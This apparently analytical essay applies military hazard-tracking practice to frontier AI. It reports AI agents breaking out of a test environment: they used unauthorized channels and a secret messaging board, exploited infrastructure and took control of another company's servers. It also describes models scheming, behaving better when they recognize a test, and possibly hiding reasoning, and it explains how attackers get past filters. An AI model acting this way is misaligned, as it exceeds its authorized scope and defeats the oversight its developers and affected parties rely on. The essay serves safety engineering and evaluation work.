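Unfinished entries are harder to interpret, because an open hazard may turn out to be minor once somebody assesses it. A program with hundreds of entries also can't necessarily stop operating until every one is complete. MIL-STD-882E allows for this by letting an authority accept a stated risk for a particular event. H73 lacked a proper assessment on which to base such a decision.

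### Was the process at fault, or the people who ignored it?

One reply to these cases is that hazard tracking works when people follow the procedure. BAE Systems took this view of its own part in the Nimrod failure. Its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its internal processes. The NASA case also gives the reply some support, because Marshall broke a written rule when it failed to report the launch constraint.

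But the rules themselves caused some of the damage. In March 1983, the shuttle program office dropped its requirement that Marshall report flight safety problems to it. The Commission found that none of Marshall's monthly lists of open problems went to the program's managers in 1984 and 1985. Waivers were also a recognized procedure at NASA. According to a review quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of the launch decision by looking for rule violations, but her eventual explanation challenged her starting assumptions.

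Another way to test the reply is to imagine that, before each accident, someone who knew the rules had read every entry in the full records and their attachments. This reader had no laboratory and couldn't collect new data.

Such a reader would have rejected a closure based on a planned fix, since McDonald's letter alone showed that the fix did not exist yet. If Mulloy and Wear's testimony is right, two readers did reject it, and the false entry went into the system anyway. Careful reading would therefore have helped only if someone had also checked the status field against the decision.

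The reader would also have noticed the unfinished Nimrod entries, because they were marked "Open" and "Unclassified". Counting them would have shown that the analysis was far from complete, and H73 was a good place to start because it concerned a catastrophic fire. The reply is largely correct about these two errors.

It is less convincing about probability ratings. In 1980, a reader who compared the 1R grade with the text beneath it could have seen that they conflicted, as Aldrich later did. A reader who saw the Nimrod hazard rated "improbable" could have asked for the leak and duct data. Nobody had done the analysis, so the reader could have found that the rating lacked support, but working out the correct rating would have required an investigation of the fleet.

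Reliance on past success would have been only partly visible in the records. By July 1985, anyone who compared the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with the measured 0.171 could see that the prediction had failed. The effect of cold was much harder to find. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol's engineers warned Marshall about the cold the night before the launch, but managers at both organizations rejected a delay.

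That night the managers looked only at flights on which the rings were damaged. The joint temperatures on those flights ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit, with no obvious pattern. The pattern became plain when the Commission added the undamaged flights. The 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had three incidents of damage, while all four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees. A problem log lists only the flights that had problems, so even a reader who studied every entry would have needed the launch temperatures of the undamaged flights to see the pattern.

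## What a hazard record for a frontier AI model would contain

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by sending commands to other software. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills when they broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The published accounts of the breach give enough detail to fill in much of a record for the hazard "an AI agent acts on computer systems outside its authorized scope".

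OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident involving several models, all with reduced safeguards. The main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained root-level (unrestricted) control of at least one machine, and accessed credentials and some internal data.

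### A worked record

The table uses the fields of Task 106 and shows how the record might have looked in late August 2026, after OpenAI published its findings. "Published" marks facts from the accounts above, and "Illustrative" marks values invented for this example. A campaign means all the cybersecurity tests on one version of a model.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents skilled at exploiting software run with reduced safeguards on infrastructure that has a route to the internet | Published facts, illustrative wording |
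| System and subsystem | OpenAI's research environment; cybersecurity evaluations | Published |
| Mode | Test | Published |
| Applicability (configuration) | Several models, chiefly an internal one comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; reduced safeguards; developer to list exact weights, prompts, tools, filters and computation budget | Published outline |
| Requirements references | The developer's own safety policy | Illustrative |
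| Causal factors | Vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure; unauthorized communication; actions at odds with the assigned tasks | Published |
| Mishap | Intrusion into another company's production servers | Published |
| Effects | Code run on 41 servers; root-level control of at least one machine; credentials and data accessed | Published |
| Initial risk code | 1B, High, per campaign | Illustrative |
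| Target risk code | 1D, Serious, per campaign | Illustrative |
| Event risk code | None yet for the next campaign | Illustrative |
| Mitigations identified | Physically separate network; single-use credentials; a monitor that halts runs; normal safeguards | Illustrative |
| Mitigations selected | Single-use credentials and the monitor | Illustrative |
| Verification method | Inspection of the network; attempts by staff and other models to break out | Illustrative |
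| Hazard status | Open | Illustrative |
| Responsible person | Head of evaluation infrastructure | Illustrative |
| Risk acceptance | None | Illustrative |
| Hazard management log | Record opened August 26, 2026 | Illustrative |

A developer can fill in most of these fields. After an incident, the system, mode, mishap and effects are matters of fact, and the developer only has to choose a responsible person.

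A developer has little to cite in the requirements field. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the University of York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan count setting safety requirements among the hardest problems for advanced AI, because the industry has no established standards to derive them from. A developer can cite its own policy, though it is free to rewrite that policy.

### Why the risk codes are hard to assign

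An agent acting outside its scope could reach almost anyone's computers. The harm would be mostly financial at a company that hosts software but could be fatal at a hospital, so the table assumes a Catastrophic mishap. The financial criterion for severity fits this hazard poorly. The Department of Defense defines monetary loss as the cost of repairs, replacement, environmental cleanup and liabilities, and injuries, plus any known fines, and a stolen password would add nothing to most of these.

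Probability has to be measured per unit of exposure, and agents have no unit as natural as flight hours. Suppose one in 20 campaigns leads to a breach and each campaign consists of 10,000 runs. The hazard is coded 1B, a High risk, when measured per campaign, but 1D, a Serious risk, when measured per run, because the chance per run is about 1 in 200,000. The campaign is the better unit when agents cooperate, because the per-run figure assumes that runs are independent. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents that worked together on a secret messaging board.

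The developer could also draw on experience with similar systems. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. But calculating a breach rate also requires counting the test campaigns without breaches, just as the O-ring data made sense only once the Commission added the undamaged flights.

Under the standard's software rules, analysts can assign a risk level without a probability. An agent that can act before anyone can safely detect and stop it fits the highest control category, Autonomous, although the Department of Defense wrote that category for software that controls hardware. If a hazard in that category is Catastrophic, the strictest software rules apply, including code analysis. Analysts can read the program that runs the agent, but the agent's behavior comes largely from the weights, which nobody can yet read in that way. The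 analysis therefore stays incomplete, and analysts have to record the risk as High in the log.

The developer could avoid the requirement for code analysis only if someone or something else had to complete each of the agent's commands and redundant safety mechanisms were in place. That would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

### Verification and acceptance

Inspectors can confirm that a monitor is installed and that the network rules match the plan. It is harder to establish whether an agent would find another way out, because no set of tests can cover everything it might try.

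The evidence about the breach is also uneven. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, the week of the breach. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behavior behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The account of how that behavior developed came from OpenAI, not the outside reviewers.

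The acceptance field may be impossible to complete. Hugging Face was responsible for the exposed servers, so it would have had to concur, but nobody knew in advance whose servers the agents would reach.

### Choosing what to log

The phrase "an AI agent acts on computer systems outside its authorized scope" describes an event, whereas a hazard under MIL-STD-882E is a condition. Feakins and colleagues follow the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which separates a hazard (a potential source of harm) from a hazardous event (an event that can cause harm). The phrase describes a hazardous event by these definitions, so the worked record states the hazard as a set of conditions instead.

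At least four kinds of condition could go in the hazard field:

| Candidate | In this case | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can find and exploit software flaws | Training that removes the skill, along with its legitimate uses |
| Misuse route | A user can trick the model into attacking a server | Blocking that route, though others may remain |
| Disposition | The model tends to exceed its limits when that helps with a task | Further training, though developers can only infer the tendency from behavior |
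| Deployment condition | Reduced safeguards and a route to the internet | A change to the setup |

Any of these could lead to a mishap, so they all meet the definition of a hazard. The choice among them determines what the developer would have to do to close the record.

A capability such as finding security flaws makes a poor entry by itself, because defenders need it too. The Department of Defense's definition of a mishap covers unintentional harm, so it is unclear whether misuse qualifies. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital intends the harm, but the developer doesn't, and the department does not specify whose intention counts. A developer that wants to log misuse has to decide this in its safety plan.

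The deployment condition is the most practical entry because engineers can inspect and change it. But according to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developer intends) as of security. If the log lists only the route to the internet, engineers can block that route and close the record while the model's disposition remains in every other product that uses the model. The disposition therefore needs its own record, linked to each deployment it affects.

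In conference slides on hazard tracking, Thacker (2012) recommends describing each hazard by its source, mechanism and outcome. Here the source is reduced safeguards combined with a route to the internet, the mechanism is agents exploiting shared infrastructure, and the outcome is the loss of control over another company's servers. His list of database fields also includes a "common hazard code", which a developer could use to link records that share a disposition.

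A log also needs a rule for how small a harm to include. Feakins and colleagues ask when goal misspecification, which means training a model toward a goal other than the one the developer intended, becomes a hazardous event. They ask whether it does so only when it could cost billions of dollars, when someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who should decide. They note that Clymer and colleagues, in an influential 2024 framework for AI safety cases, use "catastrophic" only for billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Under MIL-STD-882E, $10 million or one death is enough, so a developer using the 2024 threshold could leave out a mishap that cost fifty times the military figure.

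Deciding which uses to analyze is also hard, because a general-purpose model has no fixed intended use. It may write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, and customers keep finding uses that its developer did not plan for.

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the software company Red Hat, defines a safety hazard as unexpected behavior outside a system's defined intent and scope. The proposal would let a model's producer use the scope statement to exclude known issues that the producer cannot or does not intend to fix. A producer could then remove a hazard from the log by narrowing the scope, without changing the model. Unauthorized action by an agent is easier to define, because whoever deploys the agent can list the machines it may access, whatever the task.

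### What the configuration field has to cover

For an AI agent, at least five things can change what the record describes:

- **Weights.** Further training can change a model's skills and its dispositions.
- **System prompt.** These are standing instructions that the developer or a customer places ahead of the user's messages, and they can widen or narrow what the model will do.
- **Tools.** A model that can only write text cannot reach a server, but the same model with a command line can.
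- **Filters.** Developers switch some of these off for certain tests, which exposes behavior that the filters would have blocked.
- **Computation budget.** A model that may work longer or make more attempts can solve harder problems.

Three versions of the weights, ten system prompts, twenty sets of tools, four filter settings and three budgets make 7,200 configurations. The developer may not know about all of them, since customers write their own prompts and connect their own tools.

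A hazard record could cover a range of configurations: any system prompt, only the listed tools, filters at least as strict as a stated version, and computation up to a stated limit. The developer would then test the most permissive settings in that range. This works only if risk rises steadily as settings become more permissive, which is plausible for filters and computation. But system prompts have no order from safest to most dangerous, so nobody knows in advance which one to test.

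The field should also include the software around the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue that, for an assistant that retrieves a company's documents, access permissions and data connections often matter more than the model. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument, since the agents got out through flaws in shared infrastructure.

If a defense contractor builds a commercial model into its product and the contract includes Task 103, the contractor's tracking procedures must cover commercial off-the-shelf items. But the model's developer may change the weights or filters without changing the model's name, so the contractor's record could describe an earlier version.

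### Finding the hazards

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting but described no structured method for identifying hazards. Mylius tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a structured method that engineers use in aviation, rail and other industries.

In STPA, an analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then maps which people, teams and programs control which processes. For each command in the map, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, wrong, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen.

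Mylius applied the method to a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. He started from 18 hazards and analyzed one, the transmission of sensitive data to outsiders. The causes he found included commercial pressure to keep work going, security staff without the authority to stop it, mistaken assumptions about human reviewers, a software bug, and the lack of any check that a safety step had worked. A record whose causal factors covered only the model's behavior would omit all of these.

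Mylius's list of hazards also included an agent that sets up unauthorized communication channels. About ten months later, OpenAI's agents used unauthorized channels, although his example was a hidden connection to an outside service.

The analysis does not show that the list was complete, because Mylius took the 18 hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed. He used STPA to explain how a known hazard could arise. He also left out testing before deployment, although OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. As evidence of the effort required, he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of a service rather than the safety of an AI model.

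### Proposals for keeping the log

Sidhpurwala and colleagues come closest to designing a log. Their "hazard-aware system card" would list the hazards found by red-teaming and reviews, the probability of each, the safeguards against it and the fixes in each release. Every hazard would get an identifier, much like the CVE numbers used for software vulnerabilities. Until a central body exists to issue identifiers, each company would assign its own, which the researchers acknowledge could cause confusion and overlapping numbers.

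The sample entry describes an invented health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team assigns the identifier ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a filter and the system prompt, and publishes version 1.3 of the card with a note of the changes, so readers can see which version contains the fix. But the entry has no severity category, no test result and no signature from anyone accepting the remaining risk.

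The entry also treats a causal factor as a hazard. The hazard is that the chatbot can give dangerous medical advice, and celebrity framing is one of many ways to trigger it. Closing ASH-2025-0142 addresses that trigger but leaves the others in place.

According to an earlier entry in the same change history, version 1.2 "adjusted model parameters" to make the chatbot faster, without affecting any safety components. This would worry a system safety engineer, because if those parameters were the weights, or settings that influence the answers, the configuration had changed and the team should have reviewed every hazard in the log.

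The proposal measures probability as the chance that a hazard occurs given a particular input. MIL-STD-882E requires the frequency of mishaps, which also depends on how often the model receives that input and how often the hazard leads to a mishap. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to 1 in 1,000 celebrity questions, receives 2 million of these questions a year, and 1 in 10,000 of its dangerous answers leads to an injury. The expected number of injuries is 0.2 a year. The developer can get the rate of dangerous answers from testing and the number of questions from usage data, but may never learn how many answers led to an injury.

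Feakins and colleagues say little about the log's fields and concentrate on when risk management should happen and who should own the risk. They object that AI safety cases have mostly justified releasing a finished model by citing tests that found nothing seriously wrong. They think risk management should start before training and continue until the developer retires the model, with controls at each stage.

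The paper's example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This knowledge comes from training data too large to purge completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. A "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

The risk accepted in this example, however, is that training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy is a separate hazard that a mitigation introduced, so it needs its own record. The record for weapons knowledge would still contain no risk acceptance.

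### System cards and risk reports

Developers of frontier models already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests, known risks and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues think developers are well placed to keep hazard logs because they have these cards, along with published evaluations and blog posts on safety. The cards can supply much of the content of the hazard, mitigation and verification fields.

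Sidhpurwala and colleagues reviewed published cards in 2025 and found larger gaps. Few cards recorded failures in use or changes over time, and the cards did not mention safety incidents that the developer had fixed in the current release. Most focused on the model and left out the surrounding software and its controls. Companies also used different sections and measures, which made their cards hard to compare. Measured against Task 106, the cards were weakest on applicability and the history of changes.

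Feakins and colleagues describe the risk owner's decision to accept the remaining risk as implicit in developers' system cards and releases. A reader can infer from a release that someone at the company accepted that risk, but not who it was, which configuration the decision covered or how large the risk was.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A company can use a risk report to describe the overall danger from its models frankly. But unless the report is organized by hazard, it is a poor substitute for a hazard log, because readers cannot follow one hazard from discovery through mitigation and testing to a decision.

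Incident reports give much more detail about causes. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach is 37 pages long and the analysis by METR and Redwood is 91, according to Fortune, but both appeared after the harm was done. With a log, OpenAI could have opened a record in May, when the behavior emerged, and named someone responsible for it. That person would have had the job of deciding whether the July tests should go ahead. Axios reports that the company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An open record would not have guaranteed that response. NASA, for example, launched six shuttles in a row under a waived constraint.

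## Whether safeguards on AI models can be verified

To close a hazard as a verified control, a developer has to show that its safeguards work. Some argue that no AI developer can do this, because a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, which makes exhaustive verification impossible. On this view, every hazard that depends on those safeguards must stay open.

An AI model has too many possible inputs to test them all. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms. But MIL-STD-882E doesn't require exhaustive verification to close a hazard, so the number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out closure.

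### What counts as verification

The standard calls only for "appropriate" methods of verification, and its optional Task 401 allows indirect evidence, such as simulation, where a safety test isn't feasible. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative figures on how often a mishap occurs, but where none exist it has analysts use the verbal descriptions of the probability levels. Analysts can therefore fill in the probability field without a failure rate.

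Requiring exhaustive testing would also rule out most ordinary software. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years to test them all.

Engineers trust ordinary software and machinery because they can reason from the cases they tested to the cases they didn't. For example, an engineer can read a routine that adds two numbers and prove it correct for every pair. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof of this kind is practical only for systems designed to suit it. With machinery, a hydraulic valve that holds at twice its working pressure will almost certainly hold at normal pressure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that overload tests like this rarely help with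 software, which can fail on an obscure combination of events without any identifiable stress.

Proof and overload tests both work badly for refusal training and for neural-network filters. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to prove how a model will respond, and two requests that look almost alike to a person may get opposite answers. Developers have to test these safeguards mostly by sampling, which means trying many inputs, counting the failures and estimating the failure rate.

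### How much a clean run of tests shows

If a filter has an unknown chance p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers commonly set the upper bound on p at the value that would give the filter a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

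After n trials without a failure, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The same calculation put the shutoff valve's failure rate below 1 in 200 after 600 simulated leaks. To claim a rate below one in a million, the usual threshold for Improbable, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate (95 percent confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with a billion uses a day |
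|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models handle billions of queries a day, while typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands. A safeguard that just qualifies for level E when measured per use, with about one failure per million uses, could fail 365,000 times a year at a billion uses a day. The same safeguard would be at level A if it were measured per year of service.

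The daily figures overstate the danger when few requests challenge the safeguard, and many failures would do no harm. If 1 request in 100,000 sought help with a weapon, a billion requests a day would include 10,000 such requests, and a filter that missed one in a million of those would fail about once every 100 days. But to demonstrate that miss rate, the developer would have to draw its 3 million trials from dangerous requests, which are much harder to collect than ordinary ones.

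### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Software engineers faced this testing problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before it failed. The first failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear in tests of a single copy, and 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

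Fixing faults as they were found didn't make the method practical. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to under 0.1 percent. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

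Littlewood and Strigini explained that frequent faults show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and removing each of them helps less. They cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer that repeatedly attacks its own model and patches whatever gets through should expect similar diminishing returns.

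One exception partly applies to AI. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that is used rarely but can be tested quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system that takes one input a month would take only 16 days. AI models are also easy to copy, so many tests can run at once. If an answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can complete 3 million trials in about eight hours.

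However, three billion trials would take nearly a year, and a popular model is in constant use. The developer needs trials equal to about three days of the model's entire traffic to show that a safeguard fails less than once a day, and three years' worth to show that it fails less than once a year.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further period t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. If reliability is measured in uses instead of hours, 3 million uses without a failure imply a 50 percent chance of another 3 million, but only about a 0.3 percent chance of getting through a day of a billion uses without one. An observer with good prior reasons to trust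 the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

Computers have become much faster since then. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that very large test runs had become feasible, but that other doubts now mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of judging outputs.

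Judging AI models' answers is a serious problem. Nobody can read 3 million answers, so a developer needs another program, often another AI model, to grade them. If the grader catches only half of the failures, a run of n trials with no detected failures supports an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. If the grader misses one kind of failure altogether, the run sets no limit on that kind. A grader that wrongly flags 1 answer in 10,000 produces 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, and someone has to check each one.

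Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their 1993 paper. Other writers had taken it to set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, often a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required. The paper therefore doesn't prove that AI safeguards are unverifiable. It is useful for a hazard log because it shows how much evidence a given claim needs.

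### Evidence other than tests

Standards bodies have often required good engineering practice because nobody could measure the failure rate they wanted. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. It also recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Similarly, completing the software analysis and tests required by MIL-STD-882E raises confidence that the software will perform as specified, but doesn't produce a failure rate.

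Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to offer more evidence of this kind. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only part of the case for their safety.

A good development process is some evidence that a product is sound, but it is hard to determine how much. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded on all n products made with it. If an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models all had sound safeguards could claim about an 86 percent chance that the sixth will too, and only if the sixth resembles the other five. This assumption is doubtful because developers build new frontier models to do things that earlier ones could not.

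Developers also combine several safeguards. If refusal training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three will miss only one request in a billion. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish such independence at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini gave a reason to doubt that failures are independent: some inputs are harder than others, so when one version of a program fails on an input, a separately written version is more likely to fail on it too.

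Multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards can greatly understate their combined miss rate if they tend to miss the same requests. Suppose a model has three safeguards, and 1 dangerous request in 1,000 is so well disguised that it gets past each safeguard half the time. If each safeguard also misses 1 in 2,000 of the other dangerous requests, it misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. If the safeguards failed independently, all three would miss about 1 request in a billion. In this example they miss about 1 in 8,000, which is roughly 125,000 times as many. A developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the safeguards together, but then it needs enough trials to estimate the combined rate directly.

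### Attackers and changing uses

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini stressed this point about ordinary programs, observing that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

People who want to misuse a model look for requests that get past its safeguards. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million defeats a filter nearly every time. Three million random trials would probably miss it, and the developer would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. If an attacker then found the phrasing and posted it online, thousands of people could use it, and the actual failure rate would no longer match the reported one. Outside testers keep finding ways past the safeguards on deployed models.

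An attacker can also succeed by repeating a request that usually fails, because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the formula for the tester's limit gives a 95 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer in 3,000 attempts. Capping attempts per user helps only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

When a red team fails to break a model's safeguards, the developer learns something about attackers with similar skill, time and access. A hazard log could record that ten specialists who knew how the filters worked attacked them for six weeks without success. That would be good evidence that a casual user will fail, but nobody can turn it into a probability that some attacker will succeed without knowing how many attackers there will be and how capable they are.

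Legitimate use shifts as well, as customers connect new tools and find new tasks. The developer also changes the model, and strictly speaking, each new version of the weights or filters resets the count of clean trials to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except a long run without failures afterward. A developer that updates its filters every week would have to rerun its trials every week or argue that the update was too small to matter. Running 3 million trials takes eight hours, so rerunning them is practical, provided the test inputs still resemble what users send.

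### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a valve, an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, because details of its input can reveal the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how this complicated an attempt to measure a safeguard. OpenAI did the work with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior.

The safeguard was training against scheming, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while covertly pursuing others. Nobody can observe a model's aims directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting.

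They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. Different researchers had built these environments independently of the training material and with different methods, so the models couldn't do well by repeating practiced answers. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

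The training reduced deception less in a separate test. This test used conversations that OpenAI had assembled to resemble real use, including ones in which a model might claim to have finished a task that it hadn't. The rate of deception fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that this test measured deception differently, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

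One possible reason is that the models behaved better when they recognized a test. The researchers checked this by editing the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and rarer when they added it. The training against scheming also made the models more likely to recognize tests. Ordinary training to improve their skills had the same effect, so OpenAI expects the problem to grow in more capable models if training methods don't change.

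Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and the study can't show how much. Even taken at face value, 0.4 percent is 1 in 250, which is far higher than one in a million. This isn't an estimate for everyday conversations, because the simulated environments gave models an opportunity to scheme.

Running more trials doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in them. Out of 3 million clean trials, only 300,000 are informative, which raises the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior from one in a million to one in 100,000. In practice, nobody knows the percentage. If the model recognized every test, the trials would provide no limit on how often it misbehaves outside them.

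Training may remove a model's tendency to scheme, or it may teach the model to hide it better, and OpenAI notes that the two outcomes look the same from outside. The researchers tried to tell them apart by reading the model's chain of thought. That works only while models reason in text that people can follow and that reflects what drives their behavior. A developer that penalized bad thoughts during training might teach the model to stop writing them down.

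### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a passing model came to failing. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured each query's "elicitation probability", which is how likely the query is to produce a forbidden behavior. They either calculated the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer or sent the same query many times and counted how often the behavior appeared.

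Jones and colleagues base their forecast on the worst queries in a sample. Among 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate for the worst query in 1,000, and the tenth highest is a rough estimate for the worst in 100. They found that the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries moves its logarithm toward zero by about the same proportion. On suitable scales this is a straight line, so they fit one to the ten highest values and extend it.

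Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a chance of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, about 1 in 60. The developer can then forecast that 100,000 queries will include one that produces dangerous instructions about once in 60 attempts, even if it has never seen a dangerous answer.

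In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a model to write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast the value for the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for sets of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models tested, 72 percent did. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

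For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method that fitted the whole sample.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 system prompts that set a model to work in fields such as sales or medicine. They forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action on a multiple-choice question, with an average error of about 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

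An attacker can break the method's assumptions. The method requires test queries and real queries to come from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. If a model recognized tests, its elicitation probabilities would presumably be lower in testing than in use, so the forecast would be too optimistic.

The longest forecasts also covered only sets 1,000 times larger than the sample, whereas forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue that far, but they could not check without generating millions or billions of queries. They also suggest running the method on live traffic, which would reduce the mismatch between test queries and real ones and update the forecast as people's requests change.

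A developer can therefore use these forecasts to learn that a safeguard is likely to fail before it does. The forecasts are much less suitable for showing that a safeguard will hold, because unusual groups of queries missing from the sample do not affect them.

### Claims that a developer can support

Neither the standard nor ordinary engineering practice requires AI safeguards to be exhaustively verifiable. Developers can verify some claims about safeguards well. However, the claims that matter most for deliberate misuse and for a model's own dispositions are among the hardest to support.

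| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is present in this configuration | Inspection | Strong |
| A conventional control blocks a stated route, such as a network connection | Inspection, analysis and tests | Strong for that route |
| A filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of a stated kind | 3,000 representative trials without a miss | 95 percent confidence, for that configuration and kind of request |
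| A filter misses fewer than one in a million | 3 million such trials and a reliable grader | The same, but dangerous requests are hard to collect in such numbers |
| The worst query in a larger set will succeed about this often | Forecast from elicitation probabilities | Usually within a factor of ten for sets 100 times larger |
| Determined attackers will fail | Red-teaming with stated skills, time and access | A judgment without a failure rate |
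| The model has no tendency to act covertly | Tests of behavior and reading of its chain of thought | Weak while models can recognize tests |

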